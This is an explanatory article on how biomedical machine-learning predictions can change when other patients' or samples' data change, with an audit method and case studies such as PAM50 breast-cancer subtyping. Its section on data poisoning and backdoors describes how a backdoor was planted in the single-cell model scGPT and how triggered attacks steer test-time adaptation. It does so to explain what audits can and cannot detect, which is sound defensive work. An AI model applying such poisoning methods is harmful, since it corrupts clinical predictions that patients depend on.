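# Testing biomedical machine-learning models by changing the surrounding data instead of the input

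## How one patient's prediction comes to depend on other patients' data

Some machine-learning models in biomedicine compute a patient's result partly from other people's data. Such a model can assign the same tumour sample a different subtype when a laboratory processes it with a different group of samples, even though the tumour's own measurements are identical. The same can happen with a single cell, a medical image or a heartbeat. An auditor can check for this by keeping one input fixed, changing the data around it and comparing the results.

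### A fixed function of one input, and the alternative

Most accounts of medical machine learning start with a simpler case, in which an algorithm uses past examples to produce a model that then makes predictions from new data. *Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), the text of a 1996 lecture, gives a typical example. A Scottish hospital had records of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain, each with 135 yes-or-no symptoms and one of nine diagnoses. A program searched the records for combinations of symptoms that went with each disease and attached a probability to each combination. This produced a classifier, a model that outputs one category from a fixed list. It needs only a new patient's symptoms to return a diagnosis, and other new patients' data don't affect the result. If f is the finished model and x is one patient's data, the prediction is f(x), and f is the same for every patient.

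Other models also use data from other patients or samples, written C, to calculate a prediction F(x; C). The input x is the target, the samples in C are its companions, and together they make up the cohort. A prediction of the form F(x; C) is called cohort-dependent.

Laboratories usually measure gene expression, the activity of a gene in a sample, by the amount of RNA that cells have copied from the gene. Raw readings vary with the equipment as well as with the patient, so analysts normalise them, which means rescaling them so that values from different samples are comparable. One simple way is to subtract the average over all the samples in hand. Suppose the target patient's reading for some gene is 8, and a rule assigns high risk to any value above zero after the subtraction. If the other three samples have readings of 4, 5 and 7, the average of all four is 6, the target patient's normalised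 value is 2, and the patient is classed as high risk. If the other readings are 9, 10 and 13, the average is 10, the normalised value is −2, and the same patient is classed as low risk. Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, use the term "test set bias" when the same algorithm can give one patient two different predictions from the same patient data.

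Definitions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do not quite settle whether a model's input is one patient or the whole cohort. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, an FDA discussion paper, contrasts locked algorithms, which apply a fixed function, with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. The risk rule above never learns and its parameters never change, but it is locked only if the input is taken to be the whole cohort rather than the individual patient.

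### Inductive and transductive prediction

Statisticians and computer scientists have an older, partly overlapping distinction between inductive and transductive prediction. *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, a review of methods that attach a confidence level to each prediction, describes inductive prediction as going first from known examples to a general rule, then from the rule to the new case. Transductive prediction goes directly from the known examples to the new case. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) distinguish transduction by its aim, which is to classify one particular example rather than find a rule for all future ones.

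Either kind of program could use the abdominal-pain records. An inductive program extracts its symptom combinations and then no longer needs the records. A transductive program keeps them, finds the old patients whose symptoms most resemble the new patient's, and returns the diagnosis most of them had. This method is called nearest neighbours.

The line between the two is blurry. A nearest-neighbour program will give an answer for any patient, so together with its records it amounts to an unwritten rule. For plain predictions without a confidence level, *Hedging predictions in machine learning* treats the difference as a practical matter of whether the program extracts and stores the rule. For an audit, it matters more whether the companion records can change between uses. The nearest-neighbour program is a fixed function of the new patient's symptoms if the hospital always keeps the same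 6,387 records, but once someone adds or deletes records, it is F(x; C) with a new C.

Some authors also use "transductive" more narrowly. *TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studies image models that adapt to a new task from a small set of labelled examples, called the context set, D. In that paper, a non-transductive system predicts the label y of one test input from that input and the context set, p(y_i | x_i, D). A transductive system also uses the other test inputs, p(y_i | x_1, …, x_m, D). Both systems are cohort-dependent because D consists of other samples' data. Changing the labelled examples can therefore alter a patient's result even if the model is non-transductive by this definition.

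### How companions enter

Companions can reach a prediction by six routes.

- Shared normalisation. Leek (2015), in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine*, describes a genomic signature as a function that predicts survival or response to therapy from a set of genes, and notes that people usually normalise across samples when they apply one. The practice is current: Aybey, Brors and Staub (2025), in *Expression signatures with specificity for type I and II IFN response*, score each sample by averaging gene values that they have first scaled across samples.
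- Voting among neighbours. Many programs that name cell types first give each cell a label from its own gene expression, the base prediction, and then revise it using similar cells or the cell's cluster, which yields the refined prediction. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026), in *CohortHijack*, audit this second stage.
- Statistics of an image batch. Many neural networks for images rescale their internal values by the mean and variance of the group of images they process together, and if they go on doing so after training, an image's prediction depends on its group. Some of the methods that Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, describe go further and adjust part of the model itself to each incoming group.
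- Thresholds updated by earlier cases. A monitoring program may compare each new score with a cut-off that it moves as earlier results come in. The companions here belong to the past, and their order can matter as well as their content.
- Labelled examples read at prediction time. Some models take in a table of patients with known outcomes, the labelled context, along with the new patient's data, and need no separate training on that table.
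- The data on which the model was fitted. Fitting, or training, sets a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to suit a collection of past cases, so a different collection would have produced a somewhat different model.

All of these routes except the last, the fitting data, act at prediction time. An auditor can take one trained model, change the companion data, run it again and see the effect directly. This works even if the program adjusts some of its own parameters to the batch, since that adjustment is part of making the prediction. Testing the influence of the fitting data takes more work, because someone has to retrain the model on each altered collection and then run every version on the same patient. The fitting data also affect models that look like a plain f(x) to their users. The abdominal-pain classifier's predictions don't depend on who else is in the waiting room, but it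 might have learned different symptom combinations if it had been trained on 6,387 records from another hospital.

The word "batch" has two senses in this field. In a laboratory, it means samples that staff process together, perhaps on the same day with the same chemicals. In computing, it means a group of inputs that a program passes through a model at once, often called a mini-batch during training. The two kinds of batch may contain the same samples, but they don't have to.

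### Why designers want the dependence

Measurements from two laboratories often differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the patients. Patil and colleagues count variation in technology, normalisation and laboratories among the most common barriers to bringing genomic signatures into use, but they acknowledge that the most effective normalisation methods use data from several patients at once. For example, if every reading from one machine is two units too high, the error cannot be detected from a single sample, but subtracting the machine's average from each reading removes it.

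Differences between scanners cause the same difficulty in imaging. A model fitted on one hospital's images may do badly on images from a new scanner with a different resolution or contrast, but a batch of those images contains information about what has changed. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason for test-time adaptation, which covers methods that update a model using the unlabelled data it is about to classify.

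When a cell's own reading is too noisy to place it firmly in one type, the cells most similar to it can also provide useful evidence if nearly all of them belong to one type. Vashagh and Vashagh accept that information from the cohort can correct isolated or uncertain labels, but they worry about what happens to the label when some of those similar cells are missing.

The correction can remove real differences between patients along with measurement errors, because subtracting the average removes a two-unit shift whatever its cause. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, and sickness raises the reading, centring each hospital's data on its own average makes the two groups look alike. In the invented example above, the companions at 9, 10 and 13 might have come from a badly adjusted machine or from three patients with unusually active genes. The arithmetic is the same in both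 cases, but the new label is an improvement only in the first.

One way to remove this dependence is to fix the surrounding data in advance. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the image-batch calculation, defines the normalised value as Norm(x, 𝒳), a function of one example and the whole set of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted that dependence only for efficient training. At prediction time, they wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically", so they replaced the batch's statistics with fixed values from the training data. The program usually accumulates a running average of the statistics during training and then freezes it, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes. Some genomics methods similarly normalise data against a "frozen" set of representative samples. In the notation used here,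 freezing replaces F(x; C) with F(x; C₀), where C₀ never changes, so the output again depends only on x.

Frozen values describe the old scanner or laboratory, so they cannot correct for a new one. Test-time adaptation goes back to using the batch's own statistics for this reason. Patil and colleagues point out that in genomics, freezing works only for measurement platforms on which somebody has already collected large numbers of representative samples. They still hold that a patient's classification should depend only on the patient's own characteristics. Wu and colleagues instead describe a trade-off between usefulness and security. There is probably no general answer to how much dependence is tolerable, but one can measure how much a given model has.

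### How cohorts change in normal work

A cohort can change without anyone tampering with it. Vashagh and Vashagh list several ordinary causes in single-cell work: analysts discard low-quality cells during quality control, sampling misses rare cells, and researchers thin out very large datasets before analysis. If two careful analysts choose slightly different quality cut-offs, the same program will receive the same cell alongside a different set of cells.

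Moving a model to another hospital changes the mix of patients as well as the equipment. Bronskill and colleagues warn that transductive systems may predict badly when the balance of classes differs from that in training, or when they have to handle one example at a time. Handling one patient at a time is normal in a clinic, while researchers usually have the whole group on file. If normalisation simply subtracts the group's mean for each gene, any patient processed alone gets a value of zero for every gene, because the mean equals the patient's own value.

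The surrounding data also changes over time. Heartbeats and test results arrive in a different order, a hospital replaces the table of labelled patients with a newer one, or a developer refits a risk model on another year's records.

### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it labels correctly. Under the FDA glossary, test data should be independent of training data. This requirement is sound, but it doesn't address how test cases influence one another. When a developer runs a cohort-dependent model on one fixed test set, each patient appears with only one group of other patients. The result shows whether F(x; C) was right for that C, but not for any other C, so a model whose labels never change with C can have the same accuracy as one whose labels change easily.

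Repeating the test with a second set of companions and comparing only the accuracy can miss changes in individual patients' predictions. Suppose a two-class model labels 90 of 100 patients correctly with each set. The ten errors may fall on the same patients both times, so that no label changes, or on entirely different patients, so that 20 people receive a different label while accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

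Calibration also fails to show whether one patient's prediction depends on other patients' data. Calibrating a model means adjusting its predicted probabilities until they match observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20 per cent probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of them should turn out to have it. Because calibration describes a group, a model can be well calibrated with either of two sets of other patients' data and still give one woman a risk of 10 per cent with the first and 30 per cent with the second. Only comparing her two results, with her own data unchanged, would reveal the difference.

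## The audit step by step, and how it differs from changing the input

The audit runs a model on the same target x twice, once with the original companions C and once with an altered set C′, and compares F(x; C) with F(x; C′). Vashagh and Vashagh describe a full protocol for single cells, and most of it also applies to patients, images and heartbeats.

### The procedure

1. Choose the targets. An auditor who wants a rate for a whole clinic or dataset needs a random sample. Vashagh and Vashagh instead chose cells that their program had labelled correctly but without much confidence, and they warn that their flip rates describe only such cells.
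2. Freeze the target's data and, if the companions act at prediction time, the trained model. If they act through the fitting data, keep the training procedure the same and vary only the cases that go into it.
3. Define the permitted changes. The auditor may remove companions, replace them, reorder them, relabel them or draw a new sample of them. Not every change matters to every model: reordering does nothing to a plain average, and relabelling does nothing to a model that never uses the companions' labels.
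4. Set a budget, such as 5 per cent of the companions.
5. Recompute every step that uses the companions, such as averages, neighbours or clusters, and leave everything else alone.
6. Compare the labels before and after, both for the target and for the other samples that remain.

For target t, let A_t equal 1 if F(x_t; C′) differs from F(x_t; C), and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is the average of A_t over all targets tested, so 24 flips among 300 targets give a flip rate of 8 per cent. Collateral change is the same calculation for the remaining companions. If 2 of 400 also get a new label, collateral change is 0.5 per cent. High collateral change means that the alteration disturbed the cohort in general. If it is low, someone who checked only the cohort's overall results would probably miss the flip.

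A count of flips leaves out targets that almost change label. In a two-class model, for example, a target keeps its original label even if that label's probability falls from 90 to 51 per cent. Vashagh and Vashagh therefore also calculate a margin, the probability of the original label minus that of the most probable other label. In this example, the margin falls from 80 percentage points to 2. The target flips if the margin falls below zero.

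### Ordinary, random and worst-case changes

An audit can separately test whether the label varies when the cohort changes as it does in normal work, whether it varies when the companions change at random, and whether any change within the budget can flip it.

For the first, an auditor might rerun the program with two defensible quality cut-offs. Such changes are seldom random. If one cell type is more fragile than the rest, a quality filter will remove a larger share of that type. The filter could therefore cause more or fewer flips than removing the same number of cells at random. Random changes give a baseline that is easy to repeat and to compare across models. The worst case matters most when somebody might want a particular result, or when a developer wants to promise that no small change can alter a label.

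In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how far random changes can fall short of the worst case. Their models predicted the topic of each scientific paper in a citation network from its own words and the papers around it. The researchers could delete one link within two steps of the target paper. On the Citeseer network, accuracy was 71.6 per cent before any deletion, 67.6 per cent after random deletions and 62.7 per cent after deletions chosen by their best search. Because they were deleting only one link, they could also try every possibility, which lowered accuracy to 62.5 per cent. Random deletion caused less than half of the largest possible drop, while the search caused nearly all of it. The deleted link could be one of the target's own, so the test did not purely measure the effect of changing the surrounding data.

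A search tries many cohorts for each target and keeps the most damaging one, so its flip rate is not directly comparable with the rate for a single random draw. Suppose a target flips in 2 per cent of random draws. Over 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A search that flips this target after trying 100 cohorts may have found nothing that repeated random draws would have missed. A fair comparison gives the random method as many attempts as the search and also reports the flip rate for a single random draw.

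### Why a failed search does not prove stability

With 200 companions, checking the removal of each one separately takes 200 runs. Checking every pair takes 19,900 runs, and checking every set of three takes 1,313,400 (200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6), or about 15 days at one second per run. A budget of 5 per cent allows ten removals, and there are about 22 quadrillion sets of ten.

Even if removing any small set of companions leaves a target's label unchanged, removing a larger set can change it, because the effects of removals can combine. Suppose a program gives each target the majority type among its five nearest companions. For one target, all five belong to type A, and the next three belong to type B. Removing one of the five brings in one B, and removing two brings in two, so type A still has a majority of four to one or three to two. No removal of one or two companions changes the label. Removing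 any three of the five gives type B a majority of three to two, and the label changes. Only 10 of the 1,313,400 sets of three do this, so random draws would find one about once in 131,000 attempts.

A search can find the answer quickly by using the structure of the vote. The method in *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) removes the nearest example that shares the predicted label, takes the vote again, and repeats until the label changes. It would need three steps in the example above.

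This search is harder for most models. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given text classification. They could not retrain the model for every set, so they used influence functions, which estimate from the trained model how much removing each example would shift a prediction. Their method adds up the largest shifts until the estimated total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. It found a set for about 80 per cent of film reviews but only about 10 per cent of student essays. The essay predictions may be more stable, or the search may work less well on them, and the low success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

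Estimates can also err in the other direction. In one experiment on tweets, Yang and colleagues' method found a set of training examples to remove for 90 per cent of the test cases, but when they removed the examples and retrained the model, the prediction flipped for only 68 per cent of the test cases. An auditor who uses a shortcut to find a flip should therefore confirm it with a full run. The model's confidence can't replace the audit either, since some confident predictions depended on small sets of training examples.

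Vashagh and Vashagh found that one of their searches flipped fewer targets when they gave it more cells to choose from and a larger budget. If the budget is an upper limit, the true worst case cannot get milder as the budget grows, because every smaller change is still available. The search had therefore become worse at finding flips. When a search finds no flip, the auditor can report at most a result such as "no flip in 5,000 altered cohorts", along with how they chose those cohorts. Showing that a label is stable requires checking every permitted change, and even then the result holds only within that budget.

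### Controls

An auditor who sees a flip still has to show that the companions caused it. When Vashagh and Vashagh tested an established annotation program, they computed a hash of the target's data before and after each removal. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. Their test stopped if the two hashes differed.

The auditor has to take the hash at the right point. If the companions enter through normalisation, the target's normalised values should change, and only its raw measurements should stay identical. If the companions enter later, through a vote among neighbours, the normalised values should stay fixed too, so that the test doesn't mix the effect of normalisation with that of the vote.

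A second control is to record the base prediction, if the model has one. If the refined prediction changes and the base prediction does not, the step that uses the companions caused the change. If both change, this suggests that the test is faulty or that the auditor has overlooked a second route by which the companions affect the prediction. Models that mix in the companions' data from the start, such as the risk rule with the subtracted average, have no base prediction.

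The third control switches off the companion route. Vashagh and Vashagh's program adds the neighbours' evidence to the cell's own with an adjustable weight, so when the weight is zero, removing neighbours cannot affect the result. They ran this case, in which any flip would have revealed a mistake, and found none.

Some programs also use random steps, for instance when forming clusters, so they may give different answers for the same cohort. Running the unaltered cohort several times shows how many flips come from this randomness.

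### Changing the input instead

The usual robustness test in machine learning is input perturbation, which alters the target and keeps everything else the same. It compares F(x; C) with F(x′; C), or f(x) with f(x′) if the model uses no companions.

| | Changing the companions | Changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester alters | The presence, order, labels or data of other samples | The target's own measurements |
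| How the tester measures the budget | Number or share of companions | Distance between the old and new measurements, or how many of them change |
| Who could cause the change | Anyone who supplies, filters or orders the other samples | Anyone who handles the target's sample or file, and ordinary measurement error |
| What makes the change plausible | Normal work could have produced the new cohort | A real sample could have given the new measurements, and the correct answer is still the same |
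| Which defences help | Fixed reference data, and repeated runs on different subsamples | Filters for impossible values, and training on altered inputs |

A distance budget limits how far an altered input x′ can be from the original x. In a standard formula for altering an input, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)), the budget is ε, and L measures the model's error against the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each measurement, the direction in which a small change increases the error, and the formula moves every measurement by ε in that direction. Removing three patients from a cohort has no natural equivalent of ε. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) similarly consider the distance measures used for images unsuitable for networks. Budgets in the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, and a model that withstands a "small" change of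 one kind may fail under a "small" change of the other.

A flip is also easier to interpret when only the companions have changed. After an input perturbation, the new measurements might belong to a different kind of cell, which would make the new label correct. In the companion audit, the patient and the measurements stay the same. If the two labels are mutually exclusive and describe only the patient, at least one must be wrong. The audit does not show whether the error is in the original label, the new one, or both.

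Defences against one kind of change may do little against the other. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* studies a defence that trains a model on altered expression values. This training prepares the model for a target with unusual values, but removing a companion leaves the target's values unchanged. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest running the annotation on several subsamples and reporting how stable each cell's label is. Cells with unstable labels could then get a broader label or expert review.

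### Two studies that alter the target

In *adverSCarial*, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) present software that tests cell-type classifiers by altering the cells' own gene expression. They tested five classifiers, including one based on known marker genes, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network. They used four datasets, which came from blood, from breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node and to the liver, and from fetal kidneys.

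One of their tests changes the value of a single gene in every cell of a cluster, for example to near the top of its observed range, and checks whether the cluster gets a new name. When they switched on the gene ICAM1 this way, the marker-based classifier renamed a cluster of naive B cells, which are immune cells, as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. At ten seconds per run, testing 20,000 genes one by one would take about 55 hours. The software instead splits the genes into 100 groups, alters each group together, and keeps halving any group that changes the label. It takes about 114 runs to find one gene that changes the label. This method can miss a gene if others in its group cancel its effect, so here too, finding nothing is weaker evidence than it would be after testing every gene.

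The classifiers differed widely in robustness. On the blood data, switching single genes on or off gave 185 successful attacks against the marker-based classifier and at most six against any of the others. The neural network, which had withstood these milder changes, failed about 200,000 times when Fievet and colleagues used values far outside the measured range. The random forest withstood every single-gene change, but all five classifiers failed once enough changes had accumulated. Fievet and colleagues conclude that analysts need to filter out aberrant values before they classify cells. That is good advice for this problem, but filtering would not detect the removal of companions, because the remaining values are all genuine.

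Their method also differs from the companion audit because it alters a whole cluster, so each cell's neighbours in that cluster change along with the cell. If the classifier names clusters by majority vote, the test cannot separate the effect of changing the target from the effect of changing its companions.

The second study uses models that do depend on companions, but changes only the query, meaning the data of the new patient whose diagnosis the model predicts. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) tested four models that classify a new patient using labelled data from other patients (the companions), and two older methods for comparison. They used six sets of gut-bacteria measurements from studies of liver cirrhosis, inflammatory bowel disease, obesity and type 2 diabetes.

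They altered the data in three ways, each meant to imitate a difference between laboratories. They removed some of the most abundant species, turned more of the measurements into zeros, or replaced zeros with values that the same species had in other samples. None of these alterations directly changed the species that best separated sick people from healthy ones. But the shares of those species still changed, because each sample's values have to add up to the same total and were rescaled after an alteration.

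Filling in zeros did the most harm. Perciballi and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC of one model, TabDPT, fell by up to 32 percentage points on cirrhosis data. They also measured the share of predictions that changed class. When they removed the most species, this share reached about 55 per cent in the bowel-disease data but stayed below 15 per cent for every model in one of the cirrhosis sets. The bowel-disease figure is fairly uncertain because the smaller class had only 25 samples, about five in each round of testing.

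That share resembles a flip rate but measures something different, because the target has changed. Perciballi and colleagues also distinguish their test from an adversarial attack, because they did not choose the alterations to maximize error. They attribute TabDPT's losses to filling in the zeros, which they say disrupts how the model matches a new patient to similar patients in the labelled context. If so, changing the context might disrupt the matching too. Testing that means keeping the patient fixed and altering the context, for instance by mislabelling some of its rows.

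### Attacks on graphs

The technical idea behind the companion audit predates its use in biomedicine. In computer science, a graph is a set of linked items, called nodes, such as the citation networks described above. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that earlier attacks on finished models treated every input as independent, so an attacker could change the prediction for an input only by altering that input. In a graph, the attacker can instead alter a neighbouring node. Their example is a fraudster who takes over some accounts to change the prediction for one he does not control.

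Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, which the adversary can alter. They call an attack direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not among the attacker nodes. The influencer attack is the closest forerunner of the companion audit, but their rules allow an attacker node to cut its own link to the target, so whether the target stays untouched depends on whether a link counts as part of its data. In single-cell annotation, by contrast, the program computes the neighbours from the measurements, so removing a companion changes nothing in the target's record.

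The budget in their experiments was the number of altered words and links. They did not think a small budget alone made a change plausible, so they added two conditions. The number of links per node had to follow nearly the same statistical pattern as before, and an attacker could add a word to a paper only if it often occurred alongside the words already there. Without these conditions, the search added words such as "david" to papers about neural networks. An audit of patients or cells needs similar conditions. Ten removals scattered across a dataset could result from a quality filter, but the removal of ten healthy cells of one type, all close to the target, would be harder to explain.

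In the influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues let the adversary alter five randomly chosen neighbours of each target, then retrained the model on the altered graph. On the Cora citation network, the model classified 90 per cent of the targets correctly before any attack, 67 per cent after influencer attacks and 1 per cent after direct attacks, which alter the target itself. On a network of political blogs, the figures were 93, 86 and 6 per cent. Influencer attacks were much less effective than direct ones, but they did change predictions, whether the model was retrained or frozen.

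Dai and colleagues tried a defence that takes little computation, dropping links at random during training so that the model would depend less on any one of them. This reduced the attacks' success rate by only about one percentage point.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is an attack that corrupts a model's training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes two common types. Triggerless poisoning changes the model's predictions for clean test images, while a backdoor changes predictions only for images that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger.

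Triggerless poisoning overlaps with the companion audit because both leave the target unmodified, change the fitting data, and test whether the prediction changes. The same test works without an attacker. Yang and colleagues removed genuine training examples, and *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) changes the labels of a few examples instead. Another version refits a clinical risk model on resampled patients, without targeting any particular patient.

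The audit does not cover backdoors that need a trigger in the target, because using one means altering the target. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) treats this as the basic difference between backdoor attacks and attacks that leave the target unchanged. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, demonstrated such a backdoor in scGPT, a large model trained on single-cell data. They altered 5 per cent of the cells used to adapt the model to pancreas data, setting low expression values to zero and slightly disturbing the rest, and gave all of these cells the same false label. The model then gave that label to 97.6 per cent of the test cells altered in the same way. Its accuracy on unaltered cells was 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for a version without the backdoor.

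An audit that compared the two versions on the same ordinary cells would probably find few flips, so a model with a working backdoor could pass. *Poisoning the Genome* describes the same pattern in DNA models, whose performance suffers only when a trigger sequence appears in the input. Detecting such an attack requires inspecting the training data or testing altered inputs.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) changes both the input and the data around it. It considers a shared service that adjusts its model to each incoming batch, where an attacker supplies some of the inputs. These steer the adjustment so that any victim's input carrying a trigger gets a chosen label, while predictions for other inputs stay much the same. A clean image in a clean batch differs from a triggered image in a hostile batch in both the target and the other inputs, so comparing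 the two cases would not isolate the effect of the other inputs. An auditor can isolate it by keeping the triggered image fixed and changing only the rest of the batch.

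## Breast-cancer gene signatures when the other patients change

One of the earliest clear cases of a prediction that changed with other patients' data comes from Kostka and Spang (2008), *Microarray Based Diagnosis Profits from Better Documentation of Gene Expression Signatures*. The patient, number 00291471, had breast cancer and was one of 89 people in a study that used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Kostka and Spang normalised the whole study's data together, fitted a signature for relapse on some of the patients, and applied it to patient 00291471, whose data had not been used to fit it. The signature predicted no relapse. They then normalised this patient's data separately with the same procedure, as if the patient had come from another hospital, and the same signature predicted a relapse.

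The procedure, called RMA (robust multi-chip average), gives every chip the same set of values. It ranks the readings on each chip, then replaces each reading with the average of the readings at that rank across all the chips. If one chip has readings of 2, 6 and 10 and another has 4, 8 and 18, both end up with 3, 7 and 14. If the second chip has readings of 0, 2 and 4 instead, both end up with 1, 4 and 7. A chip processed alone keeps its own scale because there are no other chips to average with. The signature's cut-offs fit only the scale on which Kostka and Spang derived them, so they no longer matched the patient's separately processed data.

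They repeated the comparison on eight cancer studies, splitting each at random 1,000 times. For each split, they fitted a signature on 20, 30 or 40 patients and diagnosed other patients twice, once after normalising them as a group and once after normalising each patient alone. The two diagnoses differed in a median of 18 per cent of cases, and in 30 per cent in the worst study. This share is a flip rate from a direct test of fixed inputs, because the raw data and the signature stayed the same. But the test removes all the other patients from the normalisation, a much larger change than most audits would allow. On the other hand, it leaves out differences between real hospitals, because the "outside" patients came from the same study as the signature.

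### How PAM50 assigns a subtype

Most later work on this problem uses PAM50, a classifier that sorts breast tumours into five subtypes: Luminal A, Luminal B, HER2-enriched, Basal-like and Normal-like. The subtype can affect treatment, since patients with Luminal A tumours tend to do better than those with Luminal B, HER2-enriched or Basal-like tumours. The commercial test Prosigna reports all of these subtypes except Normal-like.

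PAM50 uses the activity of 50 genes to assign a patient's tumour to one of five subtypes. For each subtype, it stores a profile of each gene's average activity in tumours of that subtype. It compares the patient's 50 values with each profile and picks the subtype with the closest match. It measures closeness with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values and ignores their size. The correlation is 1 if the patient's genes, ranked from most to least active, are in the same order as the profile's, and −1 if the order is reversed.

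A method based on the order of a patient's gene readings is unaffected by any change that applies equally to all of them, such as adding two units to every reading. But analysts usually rescale each gene separately across the cohort before they compute the correlation, and this can change the order of the genes within one patient. Suppose a patient has readings of 8, 6 and 4 for three genes, and an analyst subtracts each gene's cohort mean.

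| Gene | Patient's reading | Mean in cohort 1 | Result | Mean in cohort 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first cohort, gene A is still the patient's most active gene and gene C the least active, but in the second the order is reversed. If a subtype's profile has A highest and C lowest, the patient's correlation with it is 1 in the first cohort and −1 in the second.

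Analysts can't skip centring without consequences, because PAM50's designers built its profiles from centred data. A high value in a profile means that the gene is more active than in the other patients, not that it is more active than the patient's other genes. *An Improved, Assay Platform Agnostic, Absolute Single Sample Breast Cancer Subtype Classifier* (2020) calls this PAM50's "relativistic nature".

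### Changing the size and make-up of the group

Patil and colleagues (preprint 2014, published in *Bioinformatics* in 2015) tested PAM50 on GSE7390, a public dataset of 198 breast-cancer patients. They rescaled each gene's values to run from about 0 to 1 instead of subtracting the gene's mean. Patil's 2016 dissertation, *Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures*, includes the study and gives the formula as x′ = (x − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁), where q₁ and q₂ cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the gene's readings. A few extreme patients affect these cutoffs less than they would affect the minimum and maximum. Because q₁ and q₂ differ from gene to gene, the rescaling can also change how one patient's genes rank against each other.

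Patil and colleagues first classified all 198 patients together, assigning each a subtype. They then drew groups of 2, 10, 20, 40, 80, 100 or 120 patients at random, with 100 random draws, and rescaled and classified each group on its own. Many patients in the small groups got a different subtype than they had in the full dataset, and agreement varied widely from draw to draw.

Tiny groups do badly because the values lose the size of the differences between patients. In a group of two, for each gene, one patient gets a value of about 1 and the other about 0, however large or small the difference, so the only information left about a patient is which genes were more active than in the other patient.

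The second experiment kept the group size at 40 and varied the share of patients with ER-negative tumours, whose cells lack the receptor for the hormone oestrogen. This share was 32 per cent in the full dataset. Agreement with the original subtypes was close to its highest when the groups had about the same share, and it fell as the share moved further from that level. Patil and colleagues show the agreement in plots, and Leek, a co-author, states that as many as 30 per cent of predictions for the same patients differed when the ER mix changed.

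ER-positive and ER-negative tumours differ in the activity of many genes. In a group of only ER-positive patients, high activity in the genes typical of ER-positive tumours is average for the group, so rescaling removes much of what distinguishes these tumours from ER-negative ones. Such a group can easily arise, for example when a clinical trial admits only ER-positive patients.

Both experiments held the patients' own data and the classifier fixed, so they directly tested the influence of the other patients in the group. Patil also reports a control in which the researchers turned off the rescaling and had PAM50 rank the raw values. No patient's subtype then changed with group size or ER mix, so the rescaling must have caused the earlier changes. The researchers did not search for the most damaging group, so the worst case could be higher than 30 per cent.

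Their figures measure agreement with the subtype predicted from the full dataset, which also depends on the cohort and may be wrong. The full dataset was about 68 per cent ER-positive, while PAM50's training group was only about 46 per cent ER-positive, according to Yang, Hartman and Sifakis (2025) in *BreastSubtypeR*. A group of 40 with the training group's mix might therefore give more accurate subtypes than the full dataset and still score lower on agreement. The 30 per cent is the share of patients whose subtype changed, and the number with a wrong subtype could be higher or lower in either group.

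### How many companions are enough

If random variation in small groups causes many of the flips, a larger group should help. González-Montoro, Prato and colleagues (2017), in *Appropriate Sample Size for Standardization Parameters Estimation Reduces Misdiagnoses*, measured how large the group has to be, using seven groups totalling about 2,000 breast-cancer patients. They set aside a random tenth of each group as targets. From the remaining patients they drew samples of 10, 20, 30 and so on, calculated each gene's median in the sample, and used these medians to centre the targets' data. The targets were therefore separate from their companions, whereas every patient in Patil and colleagues' groups was both a target and a companion.

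In data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, up to 20 per cent of PAM50 subtype assignments differed from the full-group result when the sample had fewer than 50 patients. The figure tended to be below 10 per cent with about 100 patients and levelled off above 200. Basal-like tumours were the least sensitive to sample size and Luminal B tumours the most. Some patients were classified as Luminal B using the full group's medians but as Luminal A using a small sample's, which could lead a doctor to treat them less aggressively than they need.

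González-Montoro and colleagues ran the same test on a research version of MammaPrint, a 70-gene test that classifies patients as having a high or low risk of the cancer spreading. With fewer than 50 companions, up to 8 per cent of all results changed. Low-risk patients were affected more, with up to 17 per cent moving to high risk.

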